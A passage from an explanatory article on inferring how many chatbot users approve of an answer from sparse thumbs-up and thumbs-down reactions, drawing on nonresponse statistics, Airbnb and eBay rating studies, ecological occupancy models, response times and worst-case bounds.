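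At least 11% of readers must approve, because that many pressed thumbs-up after the reminder. At least 14% must disapprove, because that many pressed thumbs-down, so at most 86% approve. In general, the share who approve, a, lies between the largest u in any group and one minus the largest d. The reminder narrows the range from 5–90% to 11–86%. Every value of a in the new range fits the data from both groups exactly, if approvers' propensity to react rises from 0.05/a to 0.11/a and disapprovers' from 0.10/(1−a) to 0.14/(1−a).

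Data from the reminded readers alone would give this range. Comparing them with the other half adds information about the extra people who reacted, 6% of readers with a thumbs-up and 4% with a thumbs-down. If the reminder didn't discourage anyone from reacting, 60% of the people it prompted to react approve. But those people are only a tenth of the readers, and three quarters are still silent.

### Whom does the reminder affect?

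To get from the people the reminder drew in to everyone else, we need to know how strongly it affects each side. Let it add δ₊ to approvers' propensity to react and δ₋ to disapprovers'. The thumbs-up rate then changes by Δu = a·δ₊ and the thumbs-down rate by Δd = (1−a)·δ₋, so

Δu/Δd = [a/(1−a)] · [δ₊/δ₋]

This equation has the same form as the one for raw thumbs, with changes in place of levels. The operator now has to know whether the reminder affects approvers or disapprovers more, rather than which group reacts more.

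If the reminder adds the same number of percentage points to both propensities, the last factor is 1 and

a = Δu/(Δu + Δd) = 0.06/0.10 = 0.6

With the reminder, approvers' propensity to react rises from 8.3% to 18.3%, and disapprovers' from 25% to 35%. The raw share of thumbs-up rises from 33% to 44%, but both shares are below the true approval rate.

If the reminder multiplies both propensities by the same factor, we learn nothing about a beyond the range of its possible values. Suppose both double, so thumbs-up go from 5% to 10% and thumbs-down from 10% to 20%. The share of thumbs-up stays at 33%, and any approval rate from 10% to 80% fits. This could easily happen if people have to notice the buttons before they can press one, and the reminder makes twice as many people notice them.

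In the first example, thumbs-up more than doubled while thumbs-down rose by 40%, so the reminder can't have multiplied the probability of reacting by the same factor for approvers and disapprovers. This doesn't prove that it added equal percentage points to both. A logistic model would normally assume that the reminder multiplies both groups' *odds* of reacting by the same factor. With a factor of 2.4, that assumption also fits all four rates exactly, but it puts approval at 80% instead of the 60% implied by equal points. When reactions are rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so the logistic model comes close to assuming a common factor for the probabilities, which would reveal nothing about approval.

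A third group with a stronger reminder would provide a partial check. If reminders add equal points to both propensities, Δu/Δd must be the same for every pair of groups. The ratio would also be the same if reminders multiplied both propensities by the same factor, so passing the check doesn't establish the additive rule.

The operator can also test whether the reminder changed approval itself. If the thumbs-up rate in one group and the thumbs-down rate in the other add up to more than 100%, no single approval rate fits both groups. When only a few percent of users react, the sum can't exceed 100%, so the test can't detect a change.

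### When nearly everyone responds

The range of possible approval rates is as wide as the share of readers who stay silent. If a payment persuaded 95% of readers to rate an answer, the range would be only five percentage points wide, even if the payment affected approvers and disapprovers differently. Econometricians call this *identification at infinity*, because in many models everyone responds only if the incentive is infinitely strong. An operator would need to pay only a few hundred readers, but they would have to be chosen at random, since enthusiasts who rate everything may not share other readers' opinions. The operator could then divide the everyday rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down by the shares of readers who approve and disapprove to get each group's everyday propensity to react.

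Some surveys come close to this. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) notes that about 5% of people don't answer the employment question in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Other surveys fall far short. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of researchers in which a randomly assigned incentive and two reminders raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%. Even at the higher rate, the range for any yes-or-no question is about 95 percentage points wide.

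Extrapolating to full response is risky. In the reminder example, thumbs-up make up 33% of reactions when 15% of readers react and 44% when 25% do. A straight line through those two points reaches 124% when everyone reacts.

### Paid reviews on Airbnb

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyzes an experiment that Airbnb ran between 2014 and 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews yet. Airbnb emailed a reminder to guests who hadn't left a review within eight or nine days of checking out. For a random half of the listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon for leaving one. The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%.

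Reviews increased at every star rating, by 6.26 percentage points for five stars, 4.64 for four, 1.44 for three, 0.31 for two and 0.20 for one. The additional reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, compared with 4.48 for reviews written without a coupon, so the coupon drew in guests who were a little less enthusiastic, but few who were unhappy.

If Airbnb's offer to pay for reviews had raised every guest's propensity to review by the same number of percentage points, whatever they thought of their stay, the average rating for all guests in the experiment would be 4.28 stars. Without that assumption, the average could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.8 stars, because 63% of guests left no review even with the offer.

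The true average is probably below 4.28. Among guests offered a coupon, those who still left no review were more likely to have complained to customer service than those who left one. Fradkin and Holtz conclude that many poor stays went unreviewed despite the offer.

The figure of 4.28 also assumes that the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have left a review anyway. Payment can make people kinder. Fradkin and Holtz mention earlier work suggesting that buyers may return the favor when a seller pays for a review, though here Airbnb paid. Reviews with the same star rating had equally positive text with and without the coupon, which is mildly reassuring, but this comparison would miss the effect if the coupon made guests more generous with both stars and words.

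### A lottery in Norway

Airbnb has no record of what its silent guests thought, so nobody can check how far off 4.28 is. Dutz and colleagues could check their estimates because they studied employment, which the Norwegian government records for everyone. In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults to take a survey about work during the pandemic. The researchers analyzed the 92% invited to answer online. Each was randomly assigned a chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for taking part. Participation was 45.7% with no chance of a prize, 47.5% with a low chance and 51.6% with a high one.

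The lottery alone, without the government's records, showed that participants were not representative. Of the participants with no chance of a prize, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with a high chance. If willingness to take part were unrelated to unemployment, the two figures should have been about the same. People also seem to have answered honestly, since 98% of their answers about applying for benefits matched the records, and the match barely depended on the prize.

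This test can detect that participants were unrepresentative, but equal answers would not have ruled it out. Similarly, a reminder that doubles both thumbs-up and thumbs-down leaves a biased score unchanged.

The researchers then tried to estimate averages for the whole population from the participants alone. The records show that 57% of adults had a job before the lockdown.

| Method | Estimated share with a job |
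|---|---|
| Participants with no chance of a prize | 63% |
| Participants with a high chance of a prize | 68% |
| Range with no assumptions | 30–83% |
| Range using the lottery as an instrument | 34–83% |
| People whom the prize drew in | 102% |
| Straight-line extrapolation to the least willing | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

Raising participation made the bias worse, because nearly everyone the prize drew in had a job. The estimated share with a job in this group is above 100% because of sampling error, with a standard error of 20 points. The additive formula, Δu/(Δu + Δd), gives the same estimate for the whole population, where it is more than two standard errors too high. Heckman's model was still off by 26 points, even though it had a randomized variable that affected only participation and so didn't have to rely on the curvature of λ alone.

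Dutz and colleagues suggest that the methods failed because some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and declined while others had never seen it, and the two groups differed from participants in opposite ways. As evidence, they report that the prize drew in people who were more likely to have a job, while people who answered only after a late reminder were less likely to have one than those who answered earlier. A bigger prize can persuade only people who have seen the invitation, so the people it draws in reveal little about those who haven't. Chatbot users may well divide the same way, into those who ignore the thumbs buttons and those who have never noticed them.

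The researchers then built a model that treats noticing the invitation and agreeing to take part as separate steps. Its estimates were closer to the records than those of the other methods, and its ranges were narrower. But they designed it after seeing how the other methods had failed on the same survey. The model also assumes that people would give the same answer before and after the reminder. The researchers consider this reasonable for facts about the past but less so for attitudes, which include approval.

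### A test that users never see

A shadow variable, unlike an instrument, helps predict the missing value itself. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, give an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, and whether they did may have depended on what they thought of the child. But the researchers had a parent's report for every child. A parent's view tends to agree with the teacher's, and once we account for the teacher's view, the parent's is unlikely to affect whether the teacher returns the form.

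For thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the exclusion condition is that e₊ and e₋ are the same at every value of the shadow variable, at least among answers with the same recorded features. The *relevance* condition is that approval differs between those values.

Suppose an operator runs every piece of code that a chatbot writes but doesn't show users the result. Code that runs gets 4% thumbs-up and 4% thumbs-down. Code that fails gets 2% thumbs-up and 12% thumbs-down. If the propensities are the same for both kinds of code, the equation for constant propensities, u/e₊ + d/e₋ = 1, holds for each kind:

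0.04/e₊ + 0.04/e₋ = 1

0.02/e₊ + 0.12/e₋ = 1

These are two linear equations in 1/e₊ and 1/e₋. The solution is 1/e₊ = 20 and 1/e₋ = 5, so e₊ is 0.05 and e₋ is 0.20. Dividing the thumbs-up rates by 0.05 gives approval of 80% for code that runs and 40% for code that fails.

The propensities can vary with what the chatbot writes. Users may react to code more often than to poems, as long as their propensity to react to code doesn't depend on the hidden test once we know whether they approve.

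We can also work out approval among the silent users. If half of the chatbot's code runs, two thirds of thumbs-up and one quarter of thumbs-down are for code that runs. By the exclusion condition, the same fractions hold among silent approvers and silent disapprovers. About 52% of all silent users had code that runs, which is possible only if 64% of them approve. Adding the people who reacted brings overall approval to 60%, the average of 80% for code that runs and 40% for code that doesn't.

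### More than two verdicts

A shadow variable with two values is enough for a yes-or-no verdict but may not be enough for a rating. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, point out that two values can fail when there are three possible outcomes. Each outcome has its own unknown propensity, and each value of the shadow variable supplies one equation. Li and Mu (2026), in *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data*, explain that the shadow variable therefore needs at least as many values as the outcome. A five-star rating needs a shadow variable with at least five values, so a pass-or-fail test result isn't enough.

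The general requirement is called *completeness*. We can assign a number to each verdict and average these numbers over the people who reacted, separately for each value of the shadow variable. Completeness means that the averages can all be zero only if every number is zero. When the only verdicts are thumbs-up and thumbs-down, this means that the share of thumbs-up differs between the groups, as it does in the code example, where it is 50% for code that runs and 14% for code that fails.

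Completeness identifies the propensity to react for every verdict, but an operator can find the average under a weaker condition. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome can take any value from 0 to 1 and the shadow variable has only two values. Two accounts of the example differ in who responds but predict identical data, and the average outcome is 0.5 in both. The paper derives the exact condition under which the average is identified. An analyst could in principle check this condition, because it involves only the people who responded.

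Thumbs create a different difficulty because two buttons can't express the full range of users' feelings. Users whose code fails may be angry, while those who dislike code that runs may just find it clumsy. Suppose 20% of the angry users press thumbs-down but only 10% of the mildly disappointed ones do. Code that runs then gets 2% thumbs-down instead of 4%, and the two equations give approval rates of 91% and 45%, although the true rates are still 80% and 40%. These estimates look reasonable, so the operator has no sign that they are wrong. Users whose code fails may also stay longer to ask for a fix, which gives them more chances to press either button.

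### With only a like button

Neither method reveals the level of approval from a like button. If a reminder raises the like rate from 5% to 11%, the operator learns that it multiplied approvers' propensity to react by 2.2 and that at least 11% of readers approve. Even if the reminder adds a fixed number of points to that propensity, the six-point rise in the like rate equals a·δ₊, the share of readers who approve times the increase in their propensity, which is another product of two unknowns.

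A shadow variable does somewhat better, because it identifies approval up to scale. But if 4% of users like code that runs and 2% like code that fails, approval could be 80% and 40%, or 8% and 4%. In the thumbs example, we can solve for the level because approvers and disapprovers must add up to everyone, but a like button doesn't count disapprovers. The theory of shadow variables excludes data in which disapproval is never recorded. Li and Mu, for instance, assume that every outcome has some chance of being recorded.

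A very strong incentive to react doesn't solve the problem for a like button either. If the like rate stops rising at 60%, every approver may have pressed the button, or some approvers may never press it. The operator could see when nearly everyone had reacted only if there were both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Paying people to press like would also tempt those who disapprove to press it.

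### When the shadow variable is weak

A shadow variable can satisfy both conditions and still be almost useless. Suppose the operator's hidden test checks only for typos in the code's comments, and users approve of 62% of the code that passes and 58% of the code that fails. The propensities are still 0.05 and 0.20. With 10,000 users in each group, we would expect 310 thumbs-up and 760 thumbs-down for code that passes, and 290 and 840 for code that fails. If by chance the second group gives 800 thumbs-down instead of 840, the estimated approval rates drop to 45% and 42%. In the original example, a fluctuation of similar size, from 1,200 thumbs-down to 1,152, moves the estimates from 80% and 40% to 79% and 39%.

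Solving the two equations involves dividing by u₁d₂ − u₂d₁, where the subscripts stand for the two groups. This divisor equals e₊·e₋·(a₁ − a₂). It is 0.004 when the test finds code that fails and 0.0004 when it finds typing errors, so small random changes in the counts affect the solution much more in the second case. The divisor is also smaller when reactions are rare.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) derives a general relation between a shadow variable's relevance and the amount of data needed. The paper measures relevance by ρ, which is 0 for a useless shadow variable and 1 for the strongest possible one. The standard error of the estimate is proportional to 1/(ρ√n), where n is the sample size, so a shadow variable that is half as relevant needs four times as much data for the same precision.

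If the outcome is yes or no and ρ falls below roughly 1/√n, a correctly calculated confidence interval for how strongly responding depends on the outcome is unbounded. If the outcome is roughly bell-shaped, the computation can break down before it reaches the end of the interval, and the software then returns finite limits that look like a real result. A thousand times as much data would only slightly extend the range over which the computation works. Bücker considers the unbounded interval the better failure, because the analyst can see that the data are uninformative.

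In Bücker's simulations with a continuous outcome and ρ = 0.05, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% to 92% of runs, and increasing the sample from 500 to 8,000 didn't improve this. Intervals from a method designed for weak shadow variables contained the true value in 95% to 96% of runs, but they were bounded on both sides in at most 7% of runs. With 500 observations, one estimator that used the shadow variable had a typical error of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for ignoring the missing data.

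### Finding and testing a shadow variable

Bücker also re-examined a 2013 credit study that Bücker had co-written. A German bank had received 9,780 loan applications and accepted 4,000, so nobody knew whether the other applicants would have repaid. The study used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as a shadow variable, because it had the least to do with whether the bank accepted them. But it also had almost nothing to do with repayment. Its test statistic for relevance was 0.33, and the usual minimum is 10. The study had estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 900 times higher for applicants who would repay. By Bücker's rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 630,000 times.

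None of the 13 characteristics in the bank's data would have worked, nor would any of six in a set of 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club. Bücker proves that we should expect this when a lender selects applicants by predicting repayment. Any characteristic that improves the prediction also affects who gets a loan, so it violates the exclusion condition.

Chatbot users don't decide whether to press a button by predicting their own approval, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But it suggests looking for shadow variables among things users can't see, such as a hidden test or a language model's score for the answer.

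Relevance is easy to test by comparing the shares of thumbs-up among people who reacted, but exclusion is much harder to test. In the code example, 8% of users react to code that runs and 14% to code that fails. The whole difference comes from approval, but it could look like a direct effect of the test result on reacting. Similarly, in Bücker's simulations, where exclusion held by design, the more relevant the shadow variable was, the more it appeared to violate exclusion.

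With two groups, the equations reveal a false assumption only if they give an impossible propensity, such as one above 1. Three or more groups allow a second check, because constant propensities would put the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates on a straight line. But passing these checks doesn't confirm exclusion. The four rates in the example would be the same if 60% of users approved of both kinds of code and only their propensities to react differed. For code that runs, 6.7% of approvers and 10% of disapprovers would press a button, and for code that fails, 3.3% and 30% would.

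## Do repeated reactions, second observers or response times help?

A researcher can measure the same hidden fact more than once instead of looking for another variable. Ecologists do this when they want to know how many ponds have toads. If a surveyor hears nothing, the pond may have no toads, or it may have toads that didn't call during the visit. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) showed how return visits can separate these two cases in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*.

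### Visiting the same pond twice

Suppose toads live at 60% of ponds, and a surveyor who visits a pond with toads hears them half the time. After one visit to each pond, the surveyor has heard toads at 30% of them. As with a like rate, this figure alone doesn't reveal either probability.

A second visit to each pond gives three possible records. Here ψ is the share of ponds with toads and p is the probability of hearing them on a visit.

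| Record | Formula | Share of ponds |
|---|---|---|
| Toads heard on both visits | ψp² | 0.15 |
| Toads heard on one visit | 2ψp(1−p) | 0.30 |
| Toads never heard | (1−ψ) + ψ(1−p)² | 0.55 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives p/(2(1−p)) = 0.5, so p = 0.5. Then ψ = 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. From the ponds where toads were heard at least once, the surveyor can estimate how often a visit misses them, and so how many of the silent ponds have toads. Here, silent ponds make up 0.55 of all ponds and silent ponds with toads make up 0.15, so 27% of the silent ponds have toads.

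MacKenzie and colleagues applied the method to volunteers' records from wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%), while the estimated share of sites with toads was 49%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. The volunteers seldom missed spring peepers, a small frog. They heard them at 83% of sites, and the estimate was 85%.

The volunteers had visited each site about nine times on average. In simulations with two visits, the estimates were reasonable only if surveyors detected the species at least half the time. When detection was unlikely, the estimate often rose to 100%. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution with an estimate near 100% if the detection probability is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits.

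Chatbot reactions are much rarer than that. Suppose 60% of a million readers approve of an answer, each reader gets two separate chances to react, and approvers press like 1% of the time. Only about 60 people would press like both times, so the estimated approval rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even if every assumption of the method held.

The method assumes that toads neither arrive nor leave between visits. *Applied Raptor Ecology* describes how birds of prey can violate this assumption. If a nest fails and the adults leave, observers find nothing on later visits, so the model underestimates the chance of detection and overestimates occupancy. A user who likes an answer and later discovers that it was wrong would cause the same problem.

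The method also assumes that surveyors never report a species that isn't there. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (2011) notes that researchers have paid less attention to this error than to missed detections. If surveyors in our example wrongly reported toads on 5% of visits to empty ponds, the estimated occupancy would be 68% instead of 60%.

If the rate of false reports is a third unknown, we need a third visit, because two visits give only two independent equations. With three visits we can solve for all three unknowns, if we assume that surveyors report toads more often at ponds that have them. Statisticians call this a *latent class model*. Three different clues to the same hidden fact can replace the three visits, if each clue is informative and the clues are unrelated once we know the fact.

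### When some toads are quieter than others

The most doubtful assumption for reactions is that detection is equally likely wherever the species is present. Suppose surveyors hear toads on 80% of visits to half of the occupied ponds and on 20% of visits to the other half. The average is still 50%, but they now hear toads twice at 20.4% of ponds, once at 19.2% and never at 60.4%. The equations give p = 0.68 and ψ = 0.44. Most detections come from the noisy ponds, so the model overestimates the chance of hearing toads where they are present and counts too many silent ponds as empty.

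The model can include recorded differences such as temperature or habitat. MacKenzie and colleagues leave unrecorded differences to future work. More visits would show that detection varies, but they can't show that toads live at a pond where they never call. If toads lived at 80% of ponds and never called at a quarter of those, every possible record would be as common as if they lived at 60% and called at all of them, regardless of the number of visits.

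### Two people at the same sale

A second observer can replace a second visit. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins that ended in a sale between April and September 2002. After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, or leave no rating. Buyers left a rating in 68% of sales and sellers in 77%. About 99% of the ratings from each side were positive.

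Sales fall into 25 patterns according to who rated, how, and in what order. In the most common pattern, at 38% of sales, the seller left a positive rating and then the buyer did too. In 20% of sales only the seller rated, positively, and in 12% neither did. Five patterns cover all but 582 sales, and direct evidence of dissatisfaction comes only from those 582, about 1% of the data.

Dellarocas and Wood began with a model that ignores the order in which traders rate each other. Each trader is satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, so each sale has nine possible combinations, whose probabilities are unknown. Each kind of trader also has an unknown propensity to rate at each level of satisfaction, which adds six unknowns, for a total of 15. Each trader can do four things, counting silence, so the data supply 16 frequencies.

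Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Dellarocas and Wood prove that if any verdict can lead to any rating, the model is not identified, however many rating levels there are. It is identified if traders either report their verdict truthfully or stay silent.

A simpler example with two verdicts shows how this works. Suppose buyers behave as follows:

| | Buyer positive | Buyer negative | Buyer silent |
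|---|---|---|---|
| Seller rated positive | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Seller rated negative | 40% | 20% | 40% |

If a buyer's propensity to rate depends only on the buyer's own verdict, the seller's verdict is a shadow variable for the buyer's. The equation u/e₊ + d/e₋ = 1 then holds for each row, as in the example of code that runs or fails, and solving the two equations gives e₊ = 0.8 and e₋ = 0.4. Satisfied sellers therefore had satisfied buyers 87.5% of the time, and dissatisfied sellers had them 50% of the time. Swapping the roles gives the sellers' propensities, and with both sets we can work out what the silent pairs thought.

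Li, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data*, later proved a general version of this result. In their model, whether someone reports can depend on their own verdict and on whether the other person reported, but not on the other person's verdict. The two verdicts must also be related, as with any shadow variable. The method also fails if the two people always either both report or both stay silent, because then we never observe one person's verdict when the other is silent.

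### Honesty and returned favors

Dellarocas and Wood defend the assumption of honesty on the grounds that eBay traders seldom deal with each other twice, and so are indifferent between telling the truth and lying. But indifference is a weak reason to expect the truth, and a trader who hopes for a positive rating in return has a reason to flatter. Suppose 80% of sellers in the example are satisfied, which means that 80% of buyers are too. If a fifth of the dissatisfied buyers leave a positive rating instead of staying silent, the equations give an estimate of 85% for buyers' satisfaction, and the data don't reveal the error.

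The first model estimated that 81.5% of buyers and 88.6% of sellers were satisfied. It assumes that one trader's decision to rate doesn't affect the other's, but eBay displayed each rating as soon as someone left it. The model's estimates imply at most one sale in which both traders left a neutral rating, whereas there were seven.

If the first rating can influence the second trader's propensity to rate, there are 33 unknowns but only 25 equations. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2026) studies a similar problem, with one identification theorem for the case where giving a first response affects the second response and another for the case where the value of the first outcome does. On eBay, traders could react both to getting a rating and to its value.

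Dellarocas and Wood made up for the shortage by using the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the time a trader takes to rate follows a lognormal distribution, which differs for each verdict, and that a rating from the partner multiplies the trader's rate of responding by a constant factor. Identification therefore depends partly on the functional forms they chose. Like Ho, they confirmed only that small changes in the estimates would change the predicted data.

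| Verdict | Share of buyers | Buyers' propensity to rate | Share of sellers | Sellers' propensity to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% | 85.7% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% | 0.6% | 87% |

The propensities apply before the other trader has rated. A positive rating from the seller made satisfied buyers about 3.3 times as likely to rate at any given moment, and mildly dissatisfied buyers about a third as likely. It also made very dissatisfied buyers 2.5 times as likely to leave a negative rating, which Dellarocas and Wood think is because a seller who has already rated can't retaliate.

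The estimate for mild dissatisfaction rests on very little direct evidence. It implies about 10,400 mildly dissatisfied buyers, but only 163 buyers left a neutral rating. Much of the remaining evidence comes from sales in which neither trader left a rating. If every trader had been satisfied and had decided independently whether to rate, there would have been about 1,900 such sales, but there were 6,026. The first model can attribute this surplus only to dissatisfaction, while the second can also attribute part of it to reciprocity, since a first rating prompts another.

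Neither model allows for other reasons why two satisfied traders might both stay silent. For example, when a seller trades mostly with friends, neither side may bother to leave ratings. The second model's 95% interval for the share of satisfied buyers, 78.3% to 79.6%, reflects only the number of sales, so it is far too narrow if such silence occurred.

### Has later evidence confirmed the eBay figures?

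If we assume only that ratings were honest, between 67% and 99% of the coin buyers were satisfied, depending on what those who left no rating thought. Later eBay research gives reasons to doubt the upper figure. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* describes a measure by the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis that divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, rated or not. For the coin auctions as a whole, this measure would be 67%. The measure ranks sellers correctly only if satisfied buyers are about equally likely to rate each of them.

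In *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis looked for unhappy buyers in the messages buyers sent to sellers after paying. Buyers were more likely to stop buying on eBay after purchasing from a seller who received a larger share of negative messages. The messages reveal problems that ratings miss, but buyers choose whether to complain, just as they choose whether to leave a rating, so the messages don't measure how many buyers were satisfied.

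In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers, which made it safer for buyers to report bad experiences. Comparing ratings before and after the change wouldn't isolate its effect on reporting, because sellers may have changed too. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that lower-rated sellers tended to get better ratings after the change, though still worse than other sellers'. The change also removed the second observer, because sellers could now leave only positive ratings, which didn't distinguish good sales from bad ones. Dellarocas and Wood's method would therefore fail.

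None of these studies directly tests the 78.9% figure. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) still describe buyers' average experience as hard to estimate from ratings and note that no standard model relates buyers' experiences to their decisions to rate.

### How long a choice takes

The time someone takes to choose can carry information about how much they prefer one option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that choices alone can't show which option a person prefers on average unless we assume something about how preferences fluctuate. Suppose a person picks answer X over answer Y 60% of the time. They might prefer X by one unit on those occasions and Y by two units on the other 40%, in which case they prefer Y by 0.2 units on average.

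Response times can rule it out, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In the example, the choices of Y would be the fast ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive a condition under which X must be at least as good on average:

p·F_X(t) ≥ (1−p)·F_Y(t) for every time t

Here p is the share of choices that go to X, and F_X(t) and F_Y(t) are the fractions of X choices and Y choices that the person makes within time t. The condition means that, by every time t, the person must have chosen X at least as often as Y. This holds for any pattern of fluctuation, provided a larger difference between the options always means a faster choice, and we don't need to know how much faster.

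If the fluctuations are symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between options the person never compared. Someone who slowly chooses Z over X but quickly chooses Z over Y probably prefers X to Y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that this comparison should use a specific percentile of the response times, which they derive for each pair, rather than the average or median.

At best, this method identifies which of two answers a person prefers, and the person may think both are bad. The method also needs a choice on every occasion, and someone who never presses a button has no response time. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to study the preferences of groups in surveys and to measure distortions in their answers, but when people skip a question, there is no answer to time.

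For reward models, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents response times as a way to learn from fewer comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that infers a new person's preferences from examples of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei show that the transformer's predictions can stay wrong even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times fixes this under a standard psychological model of decisions.

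The failure that Sun and colleagues prove comes from the network, whose single simplified layer can't undo a nonlinear relationship. The choices contain enough information to recover a person's preferences. Under their assumptions about how people choose, an ordinary logistic regression on one person's choices would recover that person's preferences, as long as the examples varied in every relevant feature.

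### Mouse and gaze traces

Mouse movements, unlike response times, can be recorded for users who never react. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid workers as they asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. About ten times a second, software logged the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The workers either compared two answers side by side or rated a single answer from 1 to 5.

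In the side-by-side comparisons, models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the traces and text lengths reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read further into it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, which workers had to scroll through.

The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Some features also cover the time when workers were marking their preferences, so the mouse data may have captured the response itself.

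Using the traces, the model explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings of single answers. Chang and colleagues suggest that workers differ in how generously they rate, and observed that a worker's scores rarely changed within a session. When they asked these workers to compare each answer with the previous one, 70% of the replies favored the current answer. After they balanced the data to remove this tendency, the model predicted the preference 63% of the time, but there were only 248 examples.

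An ordinary chatbot user sees one answer at a time, so the weak result is the one that applies. These workers also had to ask at least three questions, spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation and rate every answer. A user who gets what they need from the first line and leaves would produce the short trace that predicts a bad answer in the model.

### What can a lone user supply?

A chatbot user has no trading partner who also judges the exchange. Another reader of the same answer could serve as the second observer if both readers had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because their verdicts are related. But chatbots usually write a new answer for each person.

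One user can react in two ways, however, by pressing like and by copying the text. Call approvers' propensities to do these e₁ and e₂. If only approvers do either, and doing one doesn't make the other more or less likely, then the share who do both is a·e₁·e₂, and

a = (share who like × share who copy) / share who do both

Suppose 3% of readers press like, 10% copy and 0.5% do both. Then the level of approval is a = 0.03 × 0.10 / 0.005 = 0.6. Two one-sided channels identify this level, which one such channel can't do.

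But some people react far more than others. Suppose that half of the approvers never like or copy anything, while the other half like 10% of the time and copy a third of the time, independently. Overall, 3% of readers would still like and 10% would still copy, but 1% would do both, and the formula would give an approval rate of 30% because it counts only the approvers who ever react.

A third reaction, such as sharing the answer, provides a partial check, because each pair of reactions should give the same estimate. But in this example, if the active half also shared answers independently of liking and copying them, all three pairs would give 30%, so the check would not reveal a problem.

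## What can be concluded without these assumptions?

Each method so far relies on an assumption that an operator can't confirm from the reaction log. An operator who accepts none of these assumptions can still work out the range of approval rates consistent with the log, then add assumptions one at a time to see how much each one narrows that range.

### Worst-case bounds

The econometrician Charles Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the population into people whose outcomes we see and people whose outcomes we don't. For approval, this gives

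a = (share who react)·(approval among those who react) + (share who are silent)·(approval among the silent)

We can calculate everything from the log except the last factor, the share of silent readers who approve, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If no silent reader approves, a equals u, and if all of them do, a equals 1−d. With 5% thumbs-up and 10% thumbs-down, a lies between 0.05 and 0.90, the same range we found earlier by requiring that no propensity exceed 1.

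For ratings, the width of the range is the share of silent people, as before, multiplied by the span of the scale, which is four stars on a five-star scale. If 2% of users leave ratings and those ratings average 4.5, the average for all users could be anywhere from 1.07 to 4.99.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so conservative. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, argue that pollsters should report such bounds anyway. Their example is a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

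| Assumption about voters who didn't respond | Trump's share | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 2.5 (sampling error only) |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 |
| Less favorable to Trump than respondents, by at most 10 points | 49.5% | 5.1 |

The second margin would still be 49.3 points if the pollsters had reached an unlimited number of voters at the same response rate. The last row is the most useful to a newspaper, but its assumption turns a clear lead into a tie. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a tradeoff Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range, as this table does.

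### How much more often do disapprovers react?

For a pair of thumbs, we can limit how much the two propensities differ. Let κ = e₋/e₊, the number of times more often disapprovers react than approvers. Since e₊ = u/a and e₋ = d/(1−a),

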